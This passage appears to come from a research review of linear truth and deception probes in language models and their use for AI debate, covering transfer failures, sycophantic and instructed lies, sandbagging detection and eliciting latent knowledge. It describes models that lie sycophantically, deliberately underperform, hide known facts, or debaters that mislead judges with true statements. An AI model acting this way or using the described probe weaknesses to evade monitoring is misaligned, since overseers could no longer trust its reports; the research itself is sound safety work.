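Debaters more often dispute claims that have to be worked out than claims a model can recall, such as whether Paris is in France. Poulis and colleagues built tasks that all use knowledge of city locations but require different amounts of reasoning. The easier ones were plain statements, negated statements and pairs of statements joined with "and". The harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They also included equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations, where the false answers were wrong by at most 10.

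At layer 25, a probe trained on plain city statements worked well on negations and conjunctions but much less well on counting, except with lists of two cities, which the model can handle by checking two separate facts. Training on lists of two did not help with lists of five, where that probe had an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Performance began to break down at lists of three.

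Performance also declined on arithmetic. Probes trained on single operations did well on other single operations, considerably worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones. The single-operation probes transferred much better to the easier city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96, than to equations with one more operation.

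These failures have two possible explanations, with different consequences for debate. The model may not have computed whether the statement is true by the final token, in which case no probe could find the answer there. Or it may have computed the answer and encoded it along another direction. The score of 0.82 on lists of five shows that the simpler probe missed some available information. For three-operation equations, even a probe trained on the same task reached only 0.59 under one of the prompts, so the model may not have computed the answer. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models answered these questions correctly. They note that the harder statements are longer, which could account for some of the decline, and that the largest model they tested has 9 billion parameters.

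A debater can write down intermediate results instead of doing a long calculation inside one pass through the network, so each line of its argument resembles a one-step problem. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict, well above chance and from early in a model's written reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct, and that the predictions generally improve as the reasoning continues. This makes it plausible that a model tracks whether a longer argument is succeeding, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction as it does for simple facts.

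Instructions also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For the simple city statements, the two directions were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on bare plain or negated statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. But with an instruction to judge correctness, probes trained on single-operation arithmetic classified the simple city statements almost perfectly, and probes trained on two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96, although their transfer had been weak without it. The truth direction in a model that is checking a claim may therefore differ from the one in a model that is only reading it, and debating is a different task from either.

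The results for question answering are more encouraging. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B as it processed questions with proposed answers. The questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and MMLU (which covers 57 academic and professional subjects). The probes transferred to both, and on MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU questions. Putting incorrectly answered examples before the question made almost no difference.

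To test whether this was useful, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers from the model to each trivia question and kept those that a probe classified as true. Accuracy was 55.3 percent for all the answers and 64.1 percent for the 80.3 percent that the probe accepted, so about 20 percent of the rejected answers must have been correct. The probe rejected many wrong answers, but more than a third of those it accepted were still wrong.

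### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In the experiments described so far, false statements get a fact or a calculation wrong. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of statements, covering five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical (whether described conduct is wrong). The main experiments applied logistic regression to activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the model's response.

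They also built two datasets of unusual lies. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model a multiple-choice science question. Then they asked it again, adding a short biography of the user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and the answer the user believed. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the user's answer matched the model's original one. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to match the user's 8.5 percent of the time, and less often when it had been correct or confident at first.

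For what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lies, the prompt told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user then expects false statements, so they labeled the true ones as lies. This separates literal truth from doing what the user asked for, which coincide in most datasets.

Each probe worked almost perfectly on new examples of the kind it was trained on, with an AUROC above 0.95. Transfer was another matter:

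| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five types of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes trained on one of the five types of truth worked well on the others. Some of the probes also detected lies in tests where a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or plays a deceptive role. But they were close to chance on the two new datasets, and so were probes from earlier research. Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, so a single direction could classify all of them.

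On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that detected literal truth would have an AUROC close to 0, because the labels there are reversed, while one that detected whether the model was doing what the user expected would have an AUROC close to 1. A result near 0.55 fits neither, and suggests that the instruction to be dishonest disturbs what the probe measures.

The sycophancy result may reflect persuasion rather than lying. A model that defers to a Stanford physicist may have changed its estimate of which answer is right. A perfect truth probe would then score both its changed and unchanged answers as true and find no difference between them. Ying and colleagues got the same pattern when they kept only questions on which the model had been confident, or only those it had first answered correctly. This makes persuasion less likely but does not rule it out. The ambiguity matters for debate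 because a debater also receives confident arguments from an opponent, and may respond by changing its estimate or only its stated answer.

### What a failed transfer shows

Two probes can point in apparently different directions and still agree about nearly every statement. The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ying and colleagues used a modified version, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

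cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula emphasizes directions along which those activations vary a lot. In Llama-3.3-70B an activation has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies along fewer than about 200 directions. Many of a probe's weights therefore hardly affect its scores.

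Suppose, with invented numbers, that w_A is (1, 3) and w_B is (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. It is high because the probes differ only in their second weight, which multiplies the number that varies much less.

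Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising because the measure has the same formula as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. The measure also requires a probe already trained on the target data. It therefore helps explain transfer after the fact, but an overseer cannot use it to predict whether a probe will work on questions that nobody can label.

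Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular truth directions with and without an instruction, but they used ordinary cosine similarity, which could have hidden some agreement. The accuracy losses they measured are better evidence that the directions really differ.

Experiments on deception support the point that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then rewrote the activations in terms of principal components, the directions along which the role-play data varied most, and searched for a small set of components that would transfer. A probe restricted to about 14 of them reached 0.832 on sandbagging, close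 to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging.

The restricted probe still learned its weights only from role-play, so the original data did contain a direction that transferred. Ordinary training had produced a probe that relied on features specific to role-play. But Yoo and Skapars needed labeled sandbagging examples to choose the components. When a language model chose them instead, based on descriptions of what each component seemed to encode, the AUROC was only 0.662.

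Ying and colleagues' joint probe is weaker evidence for a shared representation of truth than it first appears. A model could encode truth about chemistry in the first number of its activations and truth about history in the second. A true chemistry statement would be (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0), while a true history statement would be (0, 1) and a false one (0, −1). A probe trained on one subject would give every statement in the other a score of 0. A probe trained on both could use the direction (1, 1) and classify all four statements correctly, even though the model represents truth in the two subjects with unrelated features.

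A stricter test is whether a joint probe works on a topic or kind of lie left out of its training data. Bürger and colleagues ran this test for topics, and their general direction worked on the ones left out. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it classified, and they warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

They conclude that models have truth directions that vary in how general they are. To show this, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained again on what was left. The first direction classified individual domains with 85 to 100 percent accuracy, and several later ones also worked across many domains. After removing the general directions and others that several domains shared, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but performed mostly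 near chance in the others.

In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the information a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes trained on the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. In a statistical model fitted to these results, most of the structure lay in directions shared by three to six domains, with less in a single universal direction or in directions specific to one domain. This is closer to a set of overlapping directions than to the single truth variable that would make honesty simplest for a debater.

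Several other studies have found the same unevenness in deception probes, which are related to truth probes but usually detect whether a model has an instruction or a motive to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each kind of deception reached 0.797, but this is an upper estimate because Natarajan and colleagues picked those probes after seeing the results. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance.

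Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found still larger failures in four sizes of Gemma 3. Probes trained on instructed lies about simple facts scored an AUROC of at least 0.998 on similar lies. On cases where a model contradicts its own estimated belief, they scored 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model and between 0.147 and 0.217 in the other three. Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the new task did not help in the two larger models.

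Kumar concludes that deception is not a single linear direction, partly because a probe limited to one principal component reached only 0.61 to 0.80. But the component with the most variation need not be the one most related to deception, and the ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, was almost perfect on the same data. The transfer failures are stronger evidence. They show that the probes learned different directions, but not whether a shared one exists.

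The near-perfect scores within a dataset also need a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a "floor", the accuracy a classifier could reach using simple features of the input, without the model's internal computation. When Garg applied this comparison to four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, some claims held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others. Transfer tests are valuable partly because such shallow cues often disappear when the material changes.

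### How post-training changes the picture

Truth probes fail less severely on sycophancy before post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of the same models, using probes trained on the truth types other than ethics and tested on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 for the 70B chat model and 0.59 for the 8B chat model. The directions for sycophancy and factual truth were also more alike in the base models.

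Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not test whether changing the directions affects sycophancy. The result is also less stable in Alibaba's Qwen models, where the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even a score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, so post-training seems to have widened a gap that already existed.

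If the effect is real, though, it matters for debate. Post-training commonly rewards responses that people prefer, which, like debate training, pressures a model to fit its answers to what someone else believes. Either kind of training could push statements made to please the judge away from the direction that separates true from false factual claims. That direction would then help a debater less in the situations where it has the most incentive to lie.

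### Whether the model uses the general direction

The joint probe showed that one direction can classify many kinds of statement. To find out whether the model uses such a direction, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

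They then added a truth direction at layer 15 and measured how much this difference changed. A positive change means the model distinguishes the two answers better.

The domain-specific directions changed the difference by +0.05 on average, and the general direction by −0.07. Assuming natural logarithms, these changes raise the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5 percent and lower it by about 7 percent. The effects grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 where the model was already most confident in the correct answer. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially favored the wrong answer. The domain-specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable but increased the wrong answer's probability more.

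These effects are far smaller than the ones Marks and Tegmark measured on true/false labeling, where a truth direction almost directly represents the answer. Ying and colleagues asked for a name or some other fact, which is closer to what a debater has to produce.

They offer two explanations for why the general direction lowered performance. Its sycophantic component may be responsible, since the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered performance even more. Alternatively, the general direction may be a sum of local ones, as in the chemistry and history example, and only the local ones may affect the model's output. In that case, a researcher can assemble the general direction from the activations, but the model never computes it. The experiment used one model and tested only factual questions, so it can't show which explanation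 is correct.

Other steering experiments show both outcomes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a correctness direction on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B along it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest the other way changed the results by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction changed them by −0.8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no effect on two versions of a model. One of them had learned through reward training never to answer truthfully in trials labeled "rival", and no steering strength that the researchers tried made it answer truthfully in those trials.

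Debate training might produce a model close to that last case, where a probe can read the truth from the model at any time but the model's answers do not depend on that representation. A debater could still be honest by relying on the local directions, which seem to affect its answers a little. But a direction learned from factual statements would do little to help it detect that it had begun to say what the judge wanted to hear.

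## Whether probes read truth or what people believe

People label the statements that researchers use to train truth probes, so a probe can score well by reproducing what people believe. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labeled statements, and common opinion is right about 970 of them. A probe that reads only opinion would be 97 percent accurate, and the researcher could distinguish it from a probe that reads only truth using just the 30 statements that common opinion gets wrong.

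The overall score may even favor a probe that reads what people believe over one that reads truth. A model is unsure of some facts, so its representation of truth might be wrong about a random 5 percent of statements. The labels might also be wrong wherever the people who wrote them share a misconception.

| Probe | Score with correct labels | Score with labels that follow opinion | Disagreements it gets right |
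|---|---|---|---|
| Reads truth perfectly | 100% | 97% | 30 of 30 |
| Reads truth with 5% errors | 95% | 92.3% | 28 or 29 of 30 |
| Reads opinion perfectly | 97% | 100% | 0 of 30 |

The 30 disagreements would show whether the probe reads truth or what people believe, if the researcher knew which they were and had correct labels for them. But those labels would have to come from experts, so expert opinion would fit all 1,000 labels and the researcher couldn't tell whether the probe reads truth or expert opinion. Where experts are also wrong or have no view, nobody can supply correct labels, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such questions.

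A probe can also mix truth with opinion. Let a model's activation be (*at*, *bo*), where *t* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, *o* is +1 for statements people believe and −1 for the others, and *a* and *b* are the strengths with which the model encodes each. With 15 of the disagreements in each half of the data, the difference-in-averages direction is (2*a*, 1.88*b*). A true statement that people disbelieve has the activation (*a*, −*b*), so its score is

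2*a*² − 1.88*b*²

The score turns negative once *b* is about 3 percent larger than *a*. The probe then gets all 30 disagreements wrong and everything else right, even though the model represents truth perfectly. Logistic regression avoids this mistake in the toy case because only *t* separates the labels without error. Noise in *t* or in the labels would weaken that advantage.

### Direct translators and human simulators

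*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem in an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted video looks best. Some videos would show a safe diamond only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions about what the system has worked out.

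The reporter might become a direct translator, which finds where the system represents the diamond's location and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both give the same answers in training because the researchers use only cases that people can judge correctly. Their answers differ after a successful camera trick, when the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If labelers make mistakes on the training cases, training favors the simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

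One proposed remedy is to penalize complexity, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a mapping for the concepts in the question. But the translator's size depends on how far the system's concepts are from human ones. If the system represents the world as atoms, the translator has to be large to answer how many people are in a room, while the simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their argument shows that human simulators are possible but not that they are likely.

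A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't simulate a person itself. It can pick up a human simulator only if the language model already contains one. Language models may well contain one, since they learn by predicting what people write. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that earlier probing studies found as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". In their artificial language the majority is always right, but on some topics most internet text repeats a myth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* cites research in which linear probes accurately decoded beliefs from two different perspectives. If truth and opinion are both linear directions, they are equally simple to read, so preferring simple probes doesn't help to choose between them.

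### How many features look like truth

Collin Burns, first author of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) paper, argued in 2022 that researchers might be able to tell truth apart from what people believe, because a model might represent only a few features with the logical consistency that CCS looks for, such as what is true and what a person would say. A researcher could list these features and use a further test to pick out the one for truth. The answers to three yes-or-no questions would be enough to choose among eight candidates, and ten would be enough for 1,024.

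One such test could use questions that no person can answer, such as unsolved problems in mathematics. A feature for human opinion should stay near 50 percent on these questions, while a feature for what a very capable model represents as true should be far from 50 percent. The test works less well on misconceptions, because people are confident in them and the opinion feature will also be far from 50 percent.

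Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that logical structure can isolate truth. They observe that the probability of a statement being "true and commonly believed" and the probability of it being "false or not commonly believed" also sum to one. CCS is a little stricter, since it compares a statement with its own negation. Neither an unpopular truth nor its popular negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would give both a probability of zero, and CCS would penalize the probe. But a probe for popularity alone would pass, because if most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation.

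Stricter checks would rule out some of these rivals. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B", so majority opinion can fail a test that uses conjunctions. The beliefs of a single consistent person would still pass it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also reject the assumption that the candidates are few. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs has roughly the consistency that the test looks for. They prove that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

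p(x⁺) = *h*, p(x⁻) = 1 − *h*

The two probabilities always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too. The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe might be unable to express the property, and training might never find the probe, so the practical question is which features these methods find in real models.

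### Probes that find a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave language models movie reviews and trained CCS and two other label-free methods to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, all three methods fell to chance accuracy on the reviews. The other two methods sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and CCS did the same in a substantial share of its 50 runs.

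The researchers then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added that she thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their output. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

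Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this result than a representation of Alice's beliefs. CCS attaches "positive" or "negative" to the end of each prompt, so the probe may only detect whether that word matches the one in Alice's opinion. Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice gave no answer for the final text. In the earlier examples, she sorted texts by topic and always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer on companies, while the other two methods remained accurate. The evidence that probes pick up a character's unstated belief is therefore weaker, and it comes from one method.

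Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the models still represented what the review said. The label-free methods failed because another feature was more prominent. In the toy calculation, too, a small difference in strength decided which feature the probe followed.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several on LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements, using prompts that asked whether each statement was factually correct. For every method but one, the answers matched the political leaning of the statements better than their accuracy. Some of the methods train on easy labeled examples and then move to harder ones, so a few correct labels did not solve the problem.

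### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mistaken opinions in a prompt may not affect a model's own answer much. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a harder case by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make errors that followed a rule when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 31 = 66 true and 25 + 31 = 56 false.

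The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's errors. They measured success as

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a stricter test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and evaluated on Bob's hardest ones. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 percent of the gap.

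The best method also works on datasets where the model doesn't need the correct answer to answer as Bob. In one, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the model could answer as Bob without comparing the sentences. The best method recovered 86 percent of the gap there, compared with 81 percent for addition, where the truth may be present anyway because the model has to compute the correct sum to produce Bob's version of it.

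Mallen and colleagues' results depended on which layer they probed, how the models were fine-tuned, and which prompts the probes were trained on. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes followed the false answer that the model was about to give. Most of the models had received only a light form of fine-tuning, and retraining all the weights lowered the best method's recovery from 76 to 69 percent in the stricter test. CCS recovered only 15 percent of the gap when trained on all the prompts together, compared with 54 percent when trained only on Alice's easy questions.

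*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cites an argument by Cooney, Africa and Irving that researchers can properly test a lie detector only on models shown to hold information that contradicts what they say. Quirky models nearly meet this standard, because the same network answers correctly for Alice. So do the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which were trained to use a fact while denying that they know it. One of them wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which does not use activations.

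Quirky models are good evidence that a labeled probe can recover the correct answer when the model's output is wrong, but they do not show whether the probe reads truth or human belief. A probe that reads informed opinion would pass all of these tests, because Alice's correct answers are also what a well-informed person would say, and Bob's errors follow artificial rules that no population believes.

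### Statements on which truth and belief disagree

Levinstein and Herrmann's empirical objection is that probes do poorly on negated sentences. In LLaMA-30B, the accuracy of probes trained with labels fell from 81–83 percent on scientific facts to 37–41 percent when the sentences contained "not". Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60 percent. CCS scored only 50–57 percent, mostly because it had learned to detect the negation itself.

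Bürger and colleagues have since answered this objection for simple statements by training on both statements and their negations. This does not separate truth from what people believe, because people who believe a statement also reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the labels about as well as truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. They argue that a researcher can't rule out all of these properties without training on statements whose labels are themselves in doubt. They treat whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question.

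TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, where truth conflicts with popular belief. The label-free methods that Farquhar and colleagues tried on Chinchilla were inaccurate on these questions with an ordinary prompt, but improved when the prompt told the model to take each question literally. The same model can therefore yield different "truths" under different prompts. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such an instruction. That is a little too strict, because the instruction may change how the model interprets the question.

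*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a more favorable result, using falsehoods that people believed in a past era. A probe that separated these from falsehoods that people rejected at the time was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, so believed and disbelieved falsehoods seem to differ along some direction other than truth. The paper cautions that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Another difficulty is that people today reject both groups of falsehoods, so a probe that tracks present-day opinion would score them all as false, just as a truth probe would.

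Models can also hold information that their labelers lack. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators judged which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. They agreed with one another but were right only 60 percent of the time. A model was capable of far better, but prompting it with their labels didn't draw out all of its ability. A method without human labels drew out more. The experiment used the model's answers and not its activations, so it doesn't identify a truth direction, but it shows that a language model's knowledge isn't limited to what a person would conclude from the same text. The label-free method did no better than chance when the "correct" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

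Together, these experiments make it unlikely that labeled probes read only the model's next answer or the speaker's opinion. The probes may still read informed consensus, which makes little difference when the consensus is right. But a question that needs debate may have no consensus, and it is unclear what a probe's score would mean in that case.

### What the judge will believe

Debate training raises the same identification problem, with the judge's verdict in place of the label. Suppose each question has two answers, the debater chooses which to defend, and the judge picks the correct one in 970 of 1,000 debates. A debater that correctly represents which answer is true and always defends it wins 970 debates. A debater that perfectly predicts the verdict and defends that answer wins all 1,000, including the 30 in which the judge is wrong.

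A debater's predictions of the judge are imperfect. If the judge sides with the truth in a share *q* of debates and the debater predicts the verdict with accuracy *r*, following the prediction wins more often than following the truth when *r* is greater than *q*. With *r* at 0.9, the debater wins more often by following the truth if the judge is right 97 percent of the time, but by following its prediction if the judge is right 75 percent of the time. A truth variable is useful to the debater only for predicting or changing the verdict.

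An honest debater also needs to predict the judge. Alice may know that the traveler's passport will be late, but she still has to choose an explanation the judge will follow. She is honest because she uses the truth to decide what to claim and her picture of the judge only to decide how to put it, whereas a dishonest debater uses its picture of the judge for both.

The judge's eventual belief matches the truth when the judge can check the point on which the debate ends. In the prime-counting game, nobody can predict the result of the judge's final test without working out the answer. A capable opponent has a similar effect on less formal questions, because a debater who wants to predict whether a false claim will survive has to consider whether the opponent will find the flaw and explain it, and that depends partly on the claim being false. In such debates, a good predictor of the judge's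 belief would contain much of the same information as a truth variable.

The truth and what the judge believes after a debate differ when the judge starts with a confident misconception that the debate is too short to correct, or when the correct explanation uses ideas the judge can't learn in time. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone hopes. They still find a possible failure, in which an AI system tampers with the sensors using knowledge missing from the best account people could come to understand. A network that simulates people who understand that account would pass every test they can set but fail to report the tampering.

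A debater can also mislead the judge with true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-source models reliably deceive without saying anything false. In the vacation debate, Bob might truthfully say that expedited passports took two weeks last year, knowing that they now take eight. A truth variable would register his sentence as true, and he would still count as an honest debater, but a variable for what the judge will believe would register the false impression.

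The judge's belief may also be easier to compute than the truth. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who disables the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond. People will then believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber takes it. A network under pressure to save computation could predict that belief without working out whether the diamond is safe. Similarly, before doing a calculation, a debater might realize that the judge will never follow it. The reward then gives the debater no reason to find out whether the result is true.

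A network that represents both the truth and the judge's likely belief could use both to win debates, defending the truth when the judge will accept it and switching sides otherwise. In the 970 debates where the judge gets the answer right, this debater makes the same choices as an honest one. A developer who checks its honesty on questions with known answers would notice a difference only if the judge stays wrong on some of them after hearing the argument.

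## What happens to the representation of truth when a model argues a side

Most of the statements in the probing experiments had no particular speaker, but every sentence in a debate comes from someone defending a position. Step 4 of the inference requires the truth direction to keep its meaning in that setting. It may not do so in a network trained to predict text, because the next sentence depends on who is speaking as well as on what is true.

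### Inferring the speaker

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this kind of inference in artificial languages, where a researcher can calculate the best possible prediction exactly. A hidden Markov process with a few hidden states generates the text. At each step, it emits a token and moves to a state, with fixed probabilities. A reader sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states that it updates with each token.

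Let η be a row of numbers giving the probability of each hidden state. After the reader sees a token *x*, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*, and **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying gives more weight to states that made the token likely, and dividing makes the new probabilities sum to one.

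In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and three tokens. A reader's belief state is three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner means certainty about one hidden state. For this process, the points that a perfect reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next token, then used linear regression to predict the belief state from its 64 final-layer activations. A two-dimensional slice of the activations closely reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting method.

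In another process, some belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The transformer represented these states differently too. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole belief state, and the regression recovered it only from all the layers together. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that the intermediate activations of transformers trained on the three-state process form a different fractal, and only the final activations match the belief states. A probe on one layer can therefore miss something the network represents.

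These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use the belief states. They expect that a full belief state for natural language would not fit in the residual stream, so a model could represent it only in compressed form.

A reader can use the same rule to infer how reliable a speaker is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text comes from one of two equally likely speakers. The reliable one makes true statements 95 percent of the time, and the unreliable one 10 percent of the time. The speaker never changes, so the matrix for a false statement has 0.05 and 0.90 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), one false statement gives (0.025, 0.45). Dividing by the sum, 0.475, gives probabilities of 0.053 for the reliable speaker and 0.947 for the unreliable one.

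| Statements so far | Probability that the speaker is the unreliable one | Probability that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 52.5% |
| One true | 10% | 87% |
| One false | 95% | 14% |
| One false, then one true | 65% | 39% |
| Two false | 99.7% | 10% |

A single statement reveals a lot about its speaker. In a dataset of isolated statements, the truth of a claim is therefore correlated with the speaker's likely reliability, and a direction fitted to such data may mix the two. This is an interpretation, since Shai and colleagues did not study truth, but they do point out that a model trained on text from many users has to infer from context which user is writing. The co-occurrence explanation for truth directions depends on a similar inference, that after one false statement the next is more likely to be false.

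In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful sources on the internet share features, such as a formal style, and that a model infers from context whether it is continuing text from a truthful kind of source. In one test, the model Alpaca read questions about common misconceptions, and a linear probe predicted from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65 percent, only modestly better than chance. Because the model had not yet answered, the probe cannot have been detecting whether the answer was true.

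Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on arithmetic written by four invented agents, in which each operator had a right and a wrong interpretation. In one version, two agents were usually right about every operator and the other two were usually wrong. A linear probe could predict whether the model would answer truthfully, even for operators missing from the probe's training data. Predicting this was harder when each agent was right about a different set of operators. At least in this small setting, a general signal for truthfulness depended on some agents being reliable on all the operators.

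If a truth direction partly reflects how reliable the speaker is, everything an unreliable speaker says will score lower. True and false answers would both fall, so this alone would not rank false answers above true ones. The ranking would reverse only if the direction also reflected something like which answer this speaker would give.

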